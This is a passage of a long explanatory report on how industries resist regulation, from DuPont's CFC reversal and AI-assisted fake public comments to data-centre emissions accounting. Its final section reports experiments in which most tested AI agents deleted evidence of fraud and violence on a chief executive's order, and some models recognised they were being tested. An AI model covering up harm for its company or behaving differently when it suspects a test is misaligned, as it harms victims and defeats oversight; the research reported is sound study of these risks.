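Boulder has not yet reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The companies told the Supreme Court that the litigation is already harming them, but when Sotomayor asked how, Shanmugam acknowledged that the only harm so far was the legal expense. Discovery would add to that expense and could reveal documents that nobody outside the companies has seen.

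The tobacco cases show how much this can matter. Rose Cipollone, a smoker from New Jersey, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992 without receiving anything. However, their lawyers had forced the companies to produce internal papers, which other plaintiffs then used. Minnesota sued tobacco companies in 1994, and its 1998 settlement required them to put millions of pages in a public archive. The federal government drew on those documents in the trial before Kessler.

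Companies often obtain court orders that keep the documents they hand over in discovery confidential, and a settlement can leave those documents sealed. Minnesota got a public archive because it insisted on one. Discovery can also help the defendant, as it did in New York, where the state read millions of pages and still could not prove its case.

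## DuPont and the ozone layer: a producer that changed sides

DuPont, the American chemical company, was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. It argued against limits on CFCs for twelve years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised, without a court order, to stop production altogether. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that DuPont backed, countries cut CFCs by more than 80% within a decade. Historians and political scientists mostly agree about these events but not about the company's motive, which matters for whether anyone should expect an oil company to do the same.

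### Twelve years of resistance

CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it leads to more skin cancer and crop damage.

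Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. DuPont had already invited other manufacturers in 1972 to look into where its gases went, and the panel they formed eventually paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). After 1974 DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, and CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science.

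In an advertisement in *The New York Times* on June 30, 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, quotes the company's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine two weeks later.

CFC makers began losing customers before the government acted. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, though most European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the fullest account of DuPont's strategy, estimates that American makers lost about 20% of the world market. They were left with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

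In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone, the EPA proposed limits on other uses. DuPont helped set up a lobby of CFC makers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The pressure soon eased, because later academy reports lowered the forecast to between 2% and 4% and President Reagan's officials had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes after spending about $70 million on it, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

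### The ozone hole and the assessment of 1988

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every southern spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists argued for two years over whether chlorine or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused it. The discovery revived the political threat to CFC producers before that argument was settled.

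Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer in June 1986. CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for lost aerosol sales and were growing by several per cent a year. They found that continued growth would thin the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested, and advised holding production at its existing level.

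That September DuPont announced that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions". It still saw no immediate hazard, and said that measurements showed no lasting change in the world's total ozone over 20 years. But it also said that resolving the uncertainties could take decades, and it now treated them as a reason for limits rather than a reason to wait, as it had in the 1970s.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The chemistry magazine C&EN (1988) reported that on the same day, a NASA aircraft flying in the ozone hole measured chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the ozone-destroying reaction, at about 500 times its normal level. The strongest evidence against CFCs therefore came too late to influence the treaty.

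In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. Richard Heckert, the chairman, refused on March 4, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, including Europe and North America, had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The measurements DuPont had relied on in 1986 no longer supported its position. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

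The promise had no timetable and depended on substitutes becoming available, so a review in Multinational Monitor (1990) of Sharon Roan's book *Ozone Crisis* called it mostly a public relations ploy. In January 1990 DuPont still told Congress that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings). But in October 1991 the company set itself a 1996 deadline (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991). The promise turned out to be real, and DuPont's warning to Congress turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

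### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont said the scientific evidence had changed its position. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision in the week the company made it. The timing supports this explanation, since DuPont reversed itself in 1988, nine days after the panel reported. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt*, credit McFarland with convincing the executives. The political scientist Peter Haas reached a similar view from more than 35 interviews, arguing in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that a network of atmospheric scientists and officials had changed the positions of both the US government and DuPont.

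The scientific evidence explains DuPont's position in 1986 less well. The company asked for a limit on growth, which was roughly what its scientists' calculations supported. But European makers had the same science and resisted. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Something other than the evidence must explain why DuPont and Atochem acted differently.

The 1975 promise has the same weakness. It left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable, and in 1980 a forecast of 16% ozone loss had led to the creation of a lobbying group. The promise probably did make refusal awkward in March 1988, because Heckert had repeated it in his letter turning the senators down. Eleven days later the panel supplied the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

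Many writers attribute DuPont's change of sides to profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that earned the company little, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, with fewer competitors. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business and signed the 1986 statement, spoke of "tremendous market potential". Limits would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. A later DuPont manager said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry make their money when a product is new and again when it is leaving the market.

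The evidence does not support the popular version of the profit explanation, in which DuPont changed sides only once it held a secret breakthrough or its patents on CFCs had run out. The gases dated from the 1920s, so the original patents, which lasted 17 years, had expired long before. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted patents that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes and found that the number stayed flat until 1987. After the treaty, it rose by between 135% and 400% relative to the level expected from similar chemicals, depending on the method. The increase was gradual, whereas companies with finished inventions would have filed them all at once. In March 1988 DuPont still thought that its main candidate was at least five years from the market, and another had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles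 Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

Profit alone also does not explain the timing. DuPont had identified several substitutes by 1980 and published its findings. If a market for them was worth more than the CFC business, the company had reason to lobby for limits then. Instead it stopped the research, because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal, and the substitutes would be profitable only if governments restricted CFCs.

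Regulation of CFCs became more likely between 1980 and 1986. The EPA found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public but did nothing, so an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued. The settlement committed the agency to a decision on CFC production, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. After the ozone hole appeared, EPA officials were talking of an 85% cut. Steed and the head of the Alliance concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Unilateral rules had already hurt American producers in 1978. In a November 1986 newspaper article, the Alliance's chairman, Richard Barnett, supported international action and promised to resist "premature, unilateral action" by the United States, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the notes to a book on climate denial.

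This is the best single explanation for what DuPont did in 1986, and it also explains how the European producers behaved, though their governments were not threatening them. It explains March 1988 less well, because DuPont then went beyond a treaty that its rivals' governments had already signed, although DuPont's managers expected the panel's findings to lead to faster cuts.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's change of position by combining the threat of regulation, the politics of the ozone hole and the profit from substitutes, and the dates support them for 1986. Oreskes, Conway and Haas are more convincing on 1988. Parson offers a way to combine the two explanations in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), where he argues that official scientific assessments changed what governments and companies did even when the underlying findings were already well known and had not changed their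 behavior. A joint report with McFarland's name on it was harder to dispute than a journal article, and executives could see from it what regulators would do next. Grundmann, in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), also rejects any account based only on profit or only on scientific agreement.

### Why oil was harder

DuPont had about a quarter of the $2.7 billion-a-year world market for CFCs, or roughly $700 million in annual sales. Its total sales were about $30 billion, so it was giving up a little over 2% of its revenue.

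| | CFCs in the late 1980s | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading company's revenue | About 2% at DuPont | Nearly all at Exxon |
| Substitutes | About five years away, from the same companies | Decades away by Exxon's own estimate, and largely from other companies |
| Producers | 38 companies | Thousands, many of them state-owned |
| Cost to users | A tiny part of the price of a refrigerator | A large part of the cost of driving or electricity |
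| Visible harm | A measured loss within 14 years of the first warning | Warming that Exxon expected to stand out around 2000 |

In 1988, the former Dutch environment minister Pieter Winsemius said of the CFC makers, "You can put them all in one room," and added that nobody could do that with the producers of carbon dioxide. His remarks appeared in an article quoted by a commenter on Pielke's newsletter.

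The expected costs and benefits for the United States also differed between ozone and climate change. Molina and Rowland had warned that a 10% loss of ozone might cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the Montreal cuts would have benefited Americans more than they cost even if no other country had joined. Influential studies of the Kyoto treaty found that the United States would pay more than it gained. Sunstein also thinks that American makers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, but Dugoua's patent counts contradict this.

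The most important of these differences is probably who would sell the replacement. When CFCs were banned, DuPont could sell refrigerator makers a more expensive gas, but a limit on oil would send drivers to companies that make batteries and solar panels. DuPont was in both industries, since it had bought Conoco, a large oil and coal producer, in 1981. In the 1986 statement it listed carbon dioxide among the gases that might warm the Earth, but asked for limits only on CFCs. That fits this explanation, though a statement from the CFC division is weak evidence of the whole company's view.

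### When a producer stops resisting

Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a harmful product. If its own country alone limits the product, it will earn 2. If a treaty limits everybody, it will earn 7, because it can sell the substitute at a good price. When it resists, there is a chance p that its own country will act anyway, so it expects 10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p. Assuming that the treaty passes with the company's support, backing it pays when:

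p > (10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 2) = 37.5%

Without a substitute to sell, the company might earn only 3 under the treaty, and p would have to exceed 87.5%. Evidence of harm raises p, so the ozone hole could change DuPont's position before anyone knew what had caused it. An oil company with little to sell in place of oil can be expected to oppose regulation until it is almost certain.

The claim is that a producer stops resisting when it expects limits to come anyway and expects to sell the replacement under rules that also bind its rivals. Knowing about the harm is not enough to make it stop. The claim would be wrong if a company backed binding limits on its main product when no rule was expected and it had no replacement to sell. BP and Shell are not counterexamples, because they left the Global Climate Coalition without accepting any binding limit.

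After CFCs, DuPont and later its spin-off Chemours supported limits on the products they were leaving and opposed threats to the ones they were about to sell. The first replacements for CFCs included HCFCs, which still damage ozone, though less. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs in 1990, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of rival technologies and warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont accepted rules on the most damaging ones. It later supported phasing out HFCs, which spare the ozone but warm the climate. By then Chemours, spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. In May 2017 its chief executive met the head of the EPA to seek help promoting them and holding off more environmentally friendly rivals, according to The Intercept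 (2018).

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar gases. If the same share held for volume, prices five to ten times higher would have brought the makers between 75% and 150% of their old revenue. But DuPont's decision in 1986 depended on the profit it expected.

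The claim covers only producers, but other people kept disputing the science after the producers stopped. Fred Singer, who had also attacked climate science alongside the Global Climate Coalition, told a congressional hearing in September 1995 that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". A few weeks later Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry. By then DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had no reason to pay for such arguments, and the phase-out went ahead.

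## AI in today's disputes over pollution

DuPont and the oil companies wrote their own advertisements or hired people to write them. In 2025 a lobbying consultant in Los Angeles fought a rule on gas heaters with help from a company that sells AI-written letters. AI companies also cause pollution, because their data centres use a lot of electricity. People still made the decisions in both disputes.

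### The Los Angeles gas-appliance rules

Gas furnaces and water heaters give off nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, spent nearly two years on rules to move manufacturers towards electric heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of a manufacturer's sales in 2027, 50% in 2029 and 90% by 2036, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Manufacturers would have paid $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater sold within those targets, and $500 and $250 for each one sold beyond them. Households could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price.

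The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,490 early deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the staff also expected the rules to save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. Two board members who opposed the rules, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, put the cost at $7 billion, according to the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling against gas heater phase* (2025). If both figures are right, the health savings would have been more than three times the cost.

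Nguyen and Rodriguez also warned that households could each pay thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. Dividing $7 billion among the roughly ten million affected appliances gives about $700 each, although a household that needed rewiring could have paid far more. The polluters were mostly ordinary families, so the cost argument was more sympathetic than it would have been from a refinery.

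SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, objected openly in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that the rules would burden consumers. A coalition that included SoCalGas then persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules. On June 6, 2025, the board rejected them 7 to 5, then voted 7 to 4 to consider weaker options.

### Twenty thousand emails

Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The *Times* article also appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

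Klink had already described the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected*. He said he wanted "real emails from real voters". CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region, so 20,000 emails would be a response of about 4%. The district amended the rules halfway through, so CiviClick had to run the campaign twice, and the second round brought in three times as many emails as the first.

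Some of the emails looked suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. The staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about the one in their name.

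That shows that some emails went out without permission, but it gives little idea of how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, since a person who learns that somebody has used their name has more reason to reply than a person who wrote the email.

Nobody outside the campaign knows whether or how CiviClick used AI. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that it had not used AI for this campaign, though it does offer clients AI tools for personalising messages. In the sponsored article he had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. AI would make such messages easier to produce, but they don't require it. The district did not conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from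 AI*, but Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments" as though this were settled.

Klink has not said who paid. Clevinger said that Klink "raised the money", so it presumably came from one or more backers. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose more than 100 clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. This connection is a good reason to ask Sempra whether it paid, but it isn't evidence that it did.

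### Did the emails decide the vote?

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and people inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink and Clevinger were advertising, and Clevinger's statement that they "won by one vote" is wrong. One changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, which would still have defeated the rules, so opponents would have lost only if two members had switched.

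The board faced plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, as did Antonio Villaraigosa, a former mayor of Los Angeles. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, for and against. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Nguyen and Rodriguez, who both voted no, wrote that they had worked to rally opposition, so the emails can't have changed their minds. The emails decided the vote only if they swayed at least two of the other five members who voted no, and nothing made public so far shows whether they did.

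### Inquiries and new laws

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the emails. None of the five had opened a formal investigation by then, and none is known to have opened one since.

The officials also asked about a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an advocacy group used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send emails opposing air-quality rules. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the emails sent in their names. The oil company Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the campaign, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The Council did not say what the money was for. At least some of the emails went out before that quarter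 began, so the donation is weak evidence that Chevron paid for them.

Faking public comments doesn't require modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Contractors working for the broadband industry had submitted 8.5 million of the fake comments. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) recounts that the investigators found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fakery, though the campaign's organisers had ignored clear warning signs. A company that hires a consultant, who then hires a platform, may never learn how its supporters' letters were produced.

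California has passed two laws on the subject this year, but neither clearly covers what happened in Los Angeles. AB 1736, signed in July, forbids companies that employ lobbyists from faking public support by any method. But the act it amends covers lobbying of the state government, not local agencies, so it may not protect a regional air board. Officials have enforced the act's existing ban on such tactics only once, with a $2,000 fine in 2012.

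By contrast, SB 1159, signed on September 30, applies to government agencies generally but only forbids people to use AI to pretend that somebody contacted an agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). If Clevinger is telling the truth about AI, the law would not apply to a repeat of the Los Angeles campaign. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would hinder public participation while doing little about fraud, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Legislators then amended the bill so that people can use AI to write their own letters.

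### Can AI change people's minds?

A campaign can use AI to write to officials in the public's name, or to persuade the public itself. Kreps and Kriner tested the first use in a 2023 study, *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower. The gap would probably have been much wider if legislators had recognized which emails were written by AI.

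Research on using AI to persuade the public has grown quickly. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai et al., 2025) tested how people responded to short written arguments for policies, including a carbon tax. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied conversations about political issues between people and 19 AI models. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) studied conversations between people and AI models about candidates in national elections. All three studies measured opinions on scales of about 100 points.

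| Experiment | Participants | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, written messages | 4,829 Americans | A few points, about the same as for messages by ordinary people |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations on 707 issues | 76,977 people in Britain | About 16 points with the most persuasive set-up, and 26 among people who began by disagreeing |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | About 2,300 Americans | About 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris model |
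| Lin and colleagues, elections in Canada and Poland | About 3,600 people | About 10 points among opposition voters |

The short message about the scientific consensus in the 27-country test hardly changed support for climate action, but conversation with a model is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written, and that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

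Arguments were more persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, but personalising them added little. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign that wanted to stay accurate would have to accept a less persuasive model or check the model's claims. The 1998 plan by the American Petroleum Institute's team relied on journalists and teachers to pass on its doubts, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections directly.

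These results probably overstate what a real campaign could do. The researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, and most voters would close the chat window. The experiments also measured opinions, not what governments did. In Los Angeles, CiviClick only had to get a small minority to click, because officials who usually receive a handful of comments can't easily tell whether 20,000 emails reflect a popular movement.

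### Two ways to count a data centre's emissions

AI runs partly on electricity from coal and gas, so AI companies have an externality of their own. The location-based method, one of two ways they can count their emissions from electricity, multiplies the electricity a company uses by the emissions rate of the grid. A company whose data centres use 10 terawatt-hours (10 million megawatt-hours) a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, would count 4 million tonnes.

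The market-based method takes account of what the company bought. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each MWh it generates, separately from the electricity. If the company holds certificates for 9 TWh, it counts that electricity as zero-carbon and reports emissions only for the remaining 1 TWh, which come to 0.4 million tonnes. The reported total is a tenth as large, although the data centres and the power stations that supply them run exactly as before.

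Whether the smaller figure reflects a real cut in emissions depends on the certificates. The company has probably helped to cut emissions if it signed a 15-year contract that lets a developer borrow the money for a new wind farm, but buying spare certificates from a dam built in 1960 does almost nothing to reduce them.

The timing of generation also matters, because data centres run day and night while solar farms generate only in daylight. Suppose all the certificates come from solar farms that generate in a third of the year's hours. The data centres use only about 3.3 TWh in those hours, so a rule that matched certificates to consumption hour by hour would leave 6.7 TWh uncovered, and the company would report 2.7 million tonnes.

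Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard, companies are supposed to report both totals where certificates are available. The two totals differ widely. The figures for Google and Microsoft come from their own environmental reports, and those for Meta from a 2024 analysis by *The Guardian*.

| Emissions from purchased electricity | Location-based, million tonnes | Market-based, million tonnes |
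|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft, financial year 2024 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| Meta's data centres, 2022 | 3.8 | 0.0003 (273 tonnes) |

The two methods can also show opposite trends. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's location-based total rose by about a fifth while its market-based total fell by about a tenth. Both were accurate, so the company could choose which to emphasise. In August 2025 it announced that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, calculated with the market-based method. Based on the average emissions of the grids Google uses, the figure would be about 0.09 grams. This is a mild form of the selective sharing that tobacco companies practised, though Google publishes the location-based total in its annual report.

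The companies have a reasonable case for the market-based method. Without that method, a company that paid for new wind farms would report the same emissions as one that did nothing, so it would have less reason to pay. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the world's largest corporate buyers of renewable power, and some of those projects would not exist without them. But neither method counts the emissions from making the steel, concrete and chips in a data centre. The companies report those emissions separately, and they have been a large part of Microsoft's recent growth in emissions.

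### Lobbying over disclosure

The companies disagree about how to count clean power purchases. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that a certificate should count only if the power came from the same hour and a grid connected to the buyer's. Google had been working towards hourly matching for years and supports it. Amazon and Meta belong to a group, the Emissions First Partnership, that wants companies to get credit for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the wind or solar farm is. The group has a point, because a solar farm displaces more carbon on a grid that runs on coal than in California, but estimating avoided emissions requires estimating what would have happened without the purchase. Each company prefers the rule that best suits the power it already buys, much as DuPont preferred limits that its competitors would also have to meet.

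Technology companies have sometimes supported disclosure. In 2023 Apple and Microsoft backed a California law that makes large companies report their emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers. The Western States Petroleum Association, the oil industry's regional lobby, opposed it.

Technology companies have been more protective of figures for individual sites. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to stop it learning how much water Google's data centres used there, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave up a year later, and the data centres turned out to be using more than a quarter of its water. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, opposed by business groups, that would have made data centres report their water use. He was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without knowing how they would affect the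 industry. Companies argue that figures for one site would reveal to competitors how much computing they have and where. That may be true, but people who share a river or a power line with a data centre need those figures.

### A permit in New Mexico

The dispute over Project Jupiter, an AI data centre campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, involves both its pollution and doubtful public comments. The campus would run on fuel cells supplied with natural gas. Projections suggest that it could emit as much greenhouse gas each year as the state's largest cities combined, according to *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026). In emails obtained for Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026), state staff noted that some estimates of other pollutants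 had doubled in recent modelling. Gas burned on site counts as a direct emission of the plant's operator, and renewable certificates can't reduce that total.

The state received 17,419 comments on the project's air permit. Attorney General Raúl Torrez reported on October 14 that about 60% were copies of the same supportive form letter, and that most of the letters gave out-of-state phone numbers. Another 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, came from 17 internet addresses. Fewer than 3,000 comments fell into neither group. One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of public officials and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised the comments.

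*New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the state is investigating the project's developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure. Three residents told Source NM, a local news site, that they had shared doubts about the project or opposition to it with its canvassers, given their email addresses to get more information, and soon received emails thanking them for commenting.

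In its *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), Oracle replied that its website had also passed on hundreds of comments against the project. It said the disputed comments it had finished checking came from real residents who shared a name with somebody else, and that others needed more investigation. Torrez stressed that his findings do not show who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. Form letters and shared addresses are also normal in honest campaigns, including those run by environmental groups. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the comments.

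### How far the comparison with oil goes

The tactics used in Los Angeles, and perhaps New Mexico, resemble those of the Global Climate Coalition's time, but AI makes them cheaper. The campaign against the 1993 energy tax needed dozens of paid staff to produce local opposition, while CiviClick reached half a million people with only a database and some software. In both cases, officials heard about the cost to households from people whose backers they couldn't easily identify.

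Google and Microsoft have been more open about their emissions than Exxon was about its 1982 forecast, which it kept inside the company. Both publish their totals every year and have said that data centres are driving their emissions up. OpenAI and Anthropic had published no comparable annual totals by the end of 2025. No AI company is known to have run a campaign against climate science like the one Mobil and the coalition ran.

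The difference may come more from the companies' interests than from their honesty. Oil companies sell the fuel that produces the emissions, while data centres run equally well on wind, nuclear power or gas. Google and Microsoft's combined location-based emissions are about 21 million tonnes, less than 0.1% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A serious limit on carbon would raise their electricity bills without threatening their main product, so they have little reason to dispute the science.

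AI companies have more reason to resist anything that slows construction, because a competitor may finish first. If they come to oppose environmental rules as persistently as the oil industry did, the first signs are likely to be fights over air permits, water-use figures and grid connections.

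## Experiments in which AI agents choose between profit and harm

People made the decisions in the disputes over gas heaters and data centres. To see what AI systems would decide, researchers have put models in charge of fictional companies, or trained them to sell things, and recorded what they did when the profitable choice harmed somebody. The results vary widely between models, and small changes to the instructions can reverse them. Most of the models tested are at least a year old, so their results are a poor guide to how the latest ones would behave.

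### Deleting evidence for the company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would turn against the company they worked for, for instance when it planned to replace them. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) instead tested whether an agent would harm other people on its company's behalf. The agent monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. Its instructions made profitability its main goal and put it under the chief executive's authority. It read messages suggesting that an employee had found evidence of fraud and had then come to serious harm, and the chief executive told it to delete that employee's messages.

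In January 2026 Rivasseau ran this scenario ten times on each of 16 models and classified the 160 responses by hand. The agents complied in 105 runs, or 66%. In 85 of those runs, the agent wrote before complying that the messages were evidence of fraud or violence and that it would put the firm first. In the other 20, it deleted them with little or no explanation.

| Model | Runs in which it complied, out of 10 | With explicit reasoning | Runs in which it tried to get help |
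|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Mistral Large (each) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
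| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Capability does not explain the pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of each other, yet Gemini complied nine times out of ten and GPT-5.2 always tried to get help. The developers' training probably matters more. Rivasseau suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their models on similar scenarios, since the test borrowed its design from one Anthropic had published. If so, the four good scores may reflect only familiarity with this kind of story.

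The instructions also pushed the agents towards deleting the messages, by telling them to delete messages in suspicious cases to protect the firm from legal liability. Rivasseau added the part about liability after early tests, and the models then repeated it in their reasoning. Every run combined the profit goal with a direct order from the chief executive, so concern for profit can't be separated from plain obedience in the results.

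Small changes in the evidence also altered the results. In early tests, GPT-4.1 refused if the chief executive openly admitted to murder, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often complied even then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never complied in the final version, sometimes did when the signs of injury were fainter. This is worrying because the evidence of harm in real companies is usually faint.

Ten runs are enough to distinguish GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 but not to show that a model is safe, because a model that complied a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of refusing all ten times.

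Rivasseau also asked the four models that never complied whether they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the scenario as a test every time, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times out of ten. But the question itself was a clue, so the answers are weak evidence that the models had recognized the test beforehand. Recognizing a test could also explain some of the bad behaviour, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction has less reason to refuse.

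### Training a model to win customers

Nobody ordered any deception in El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them on the approval of an audience. For sales, the training worked like this:

1. The model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches, along with its reasoning for each.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one.
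3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it, and threw the other pitch away.

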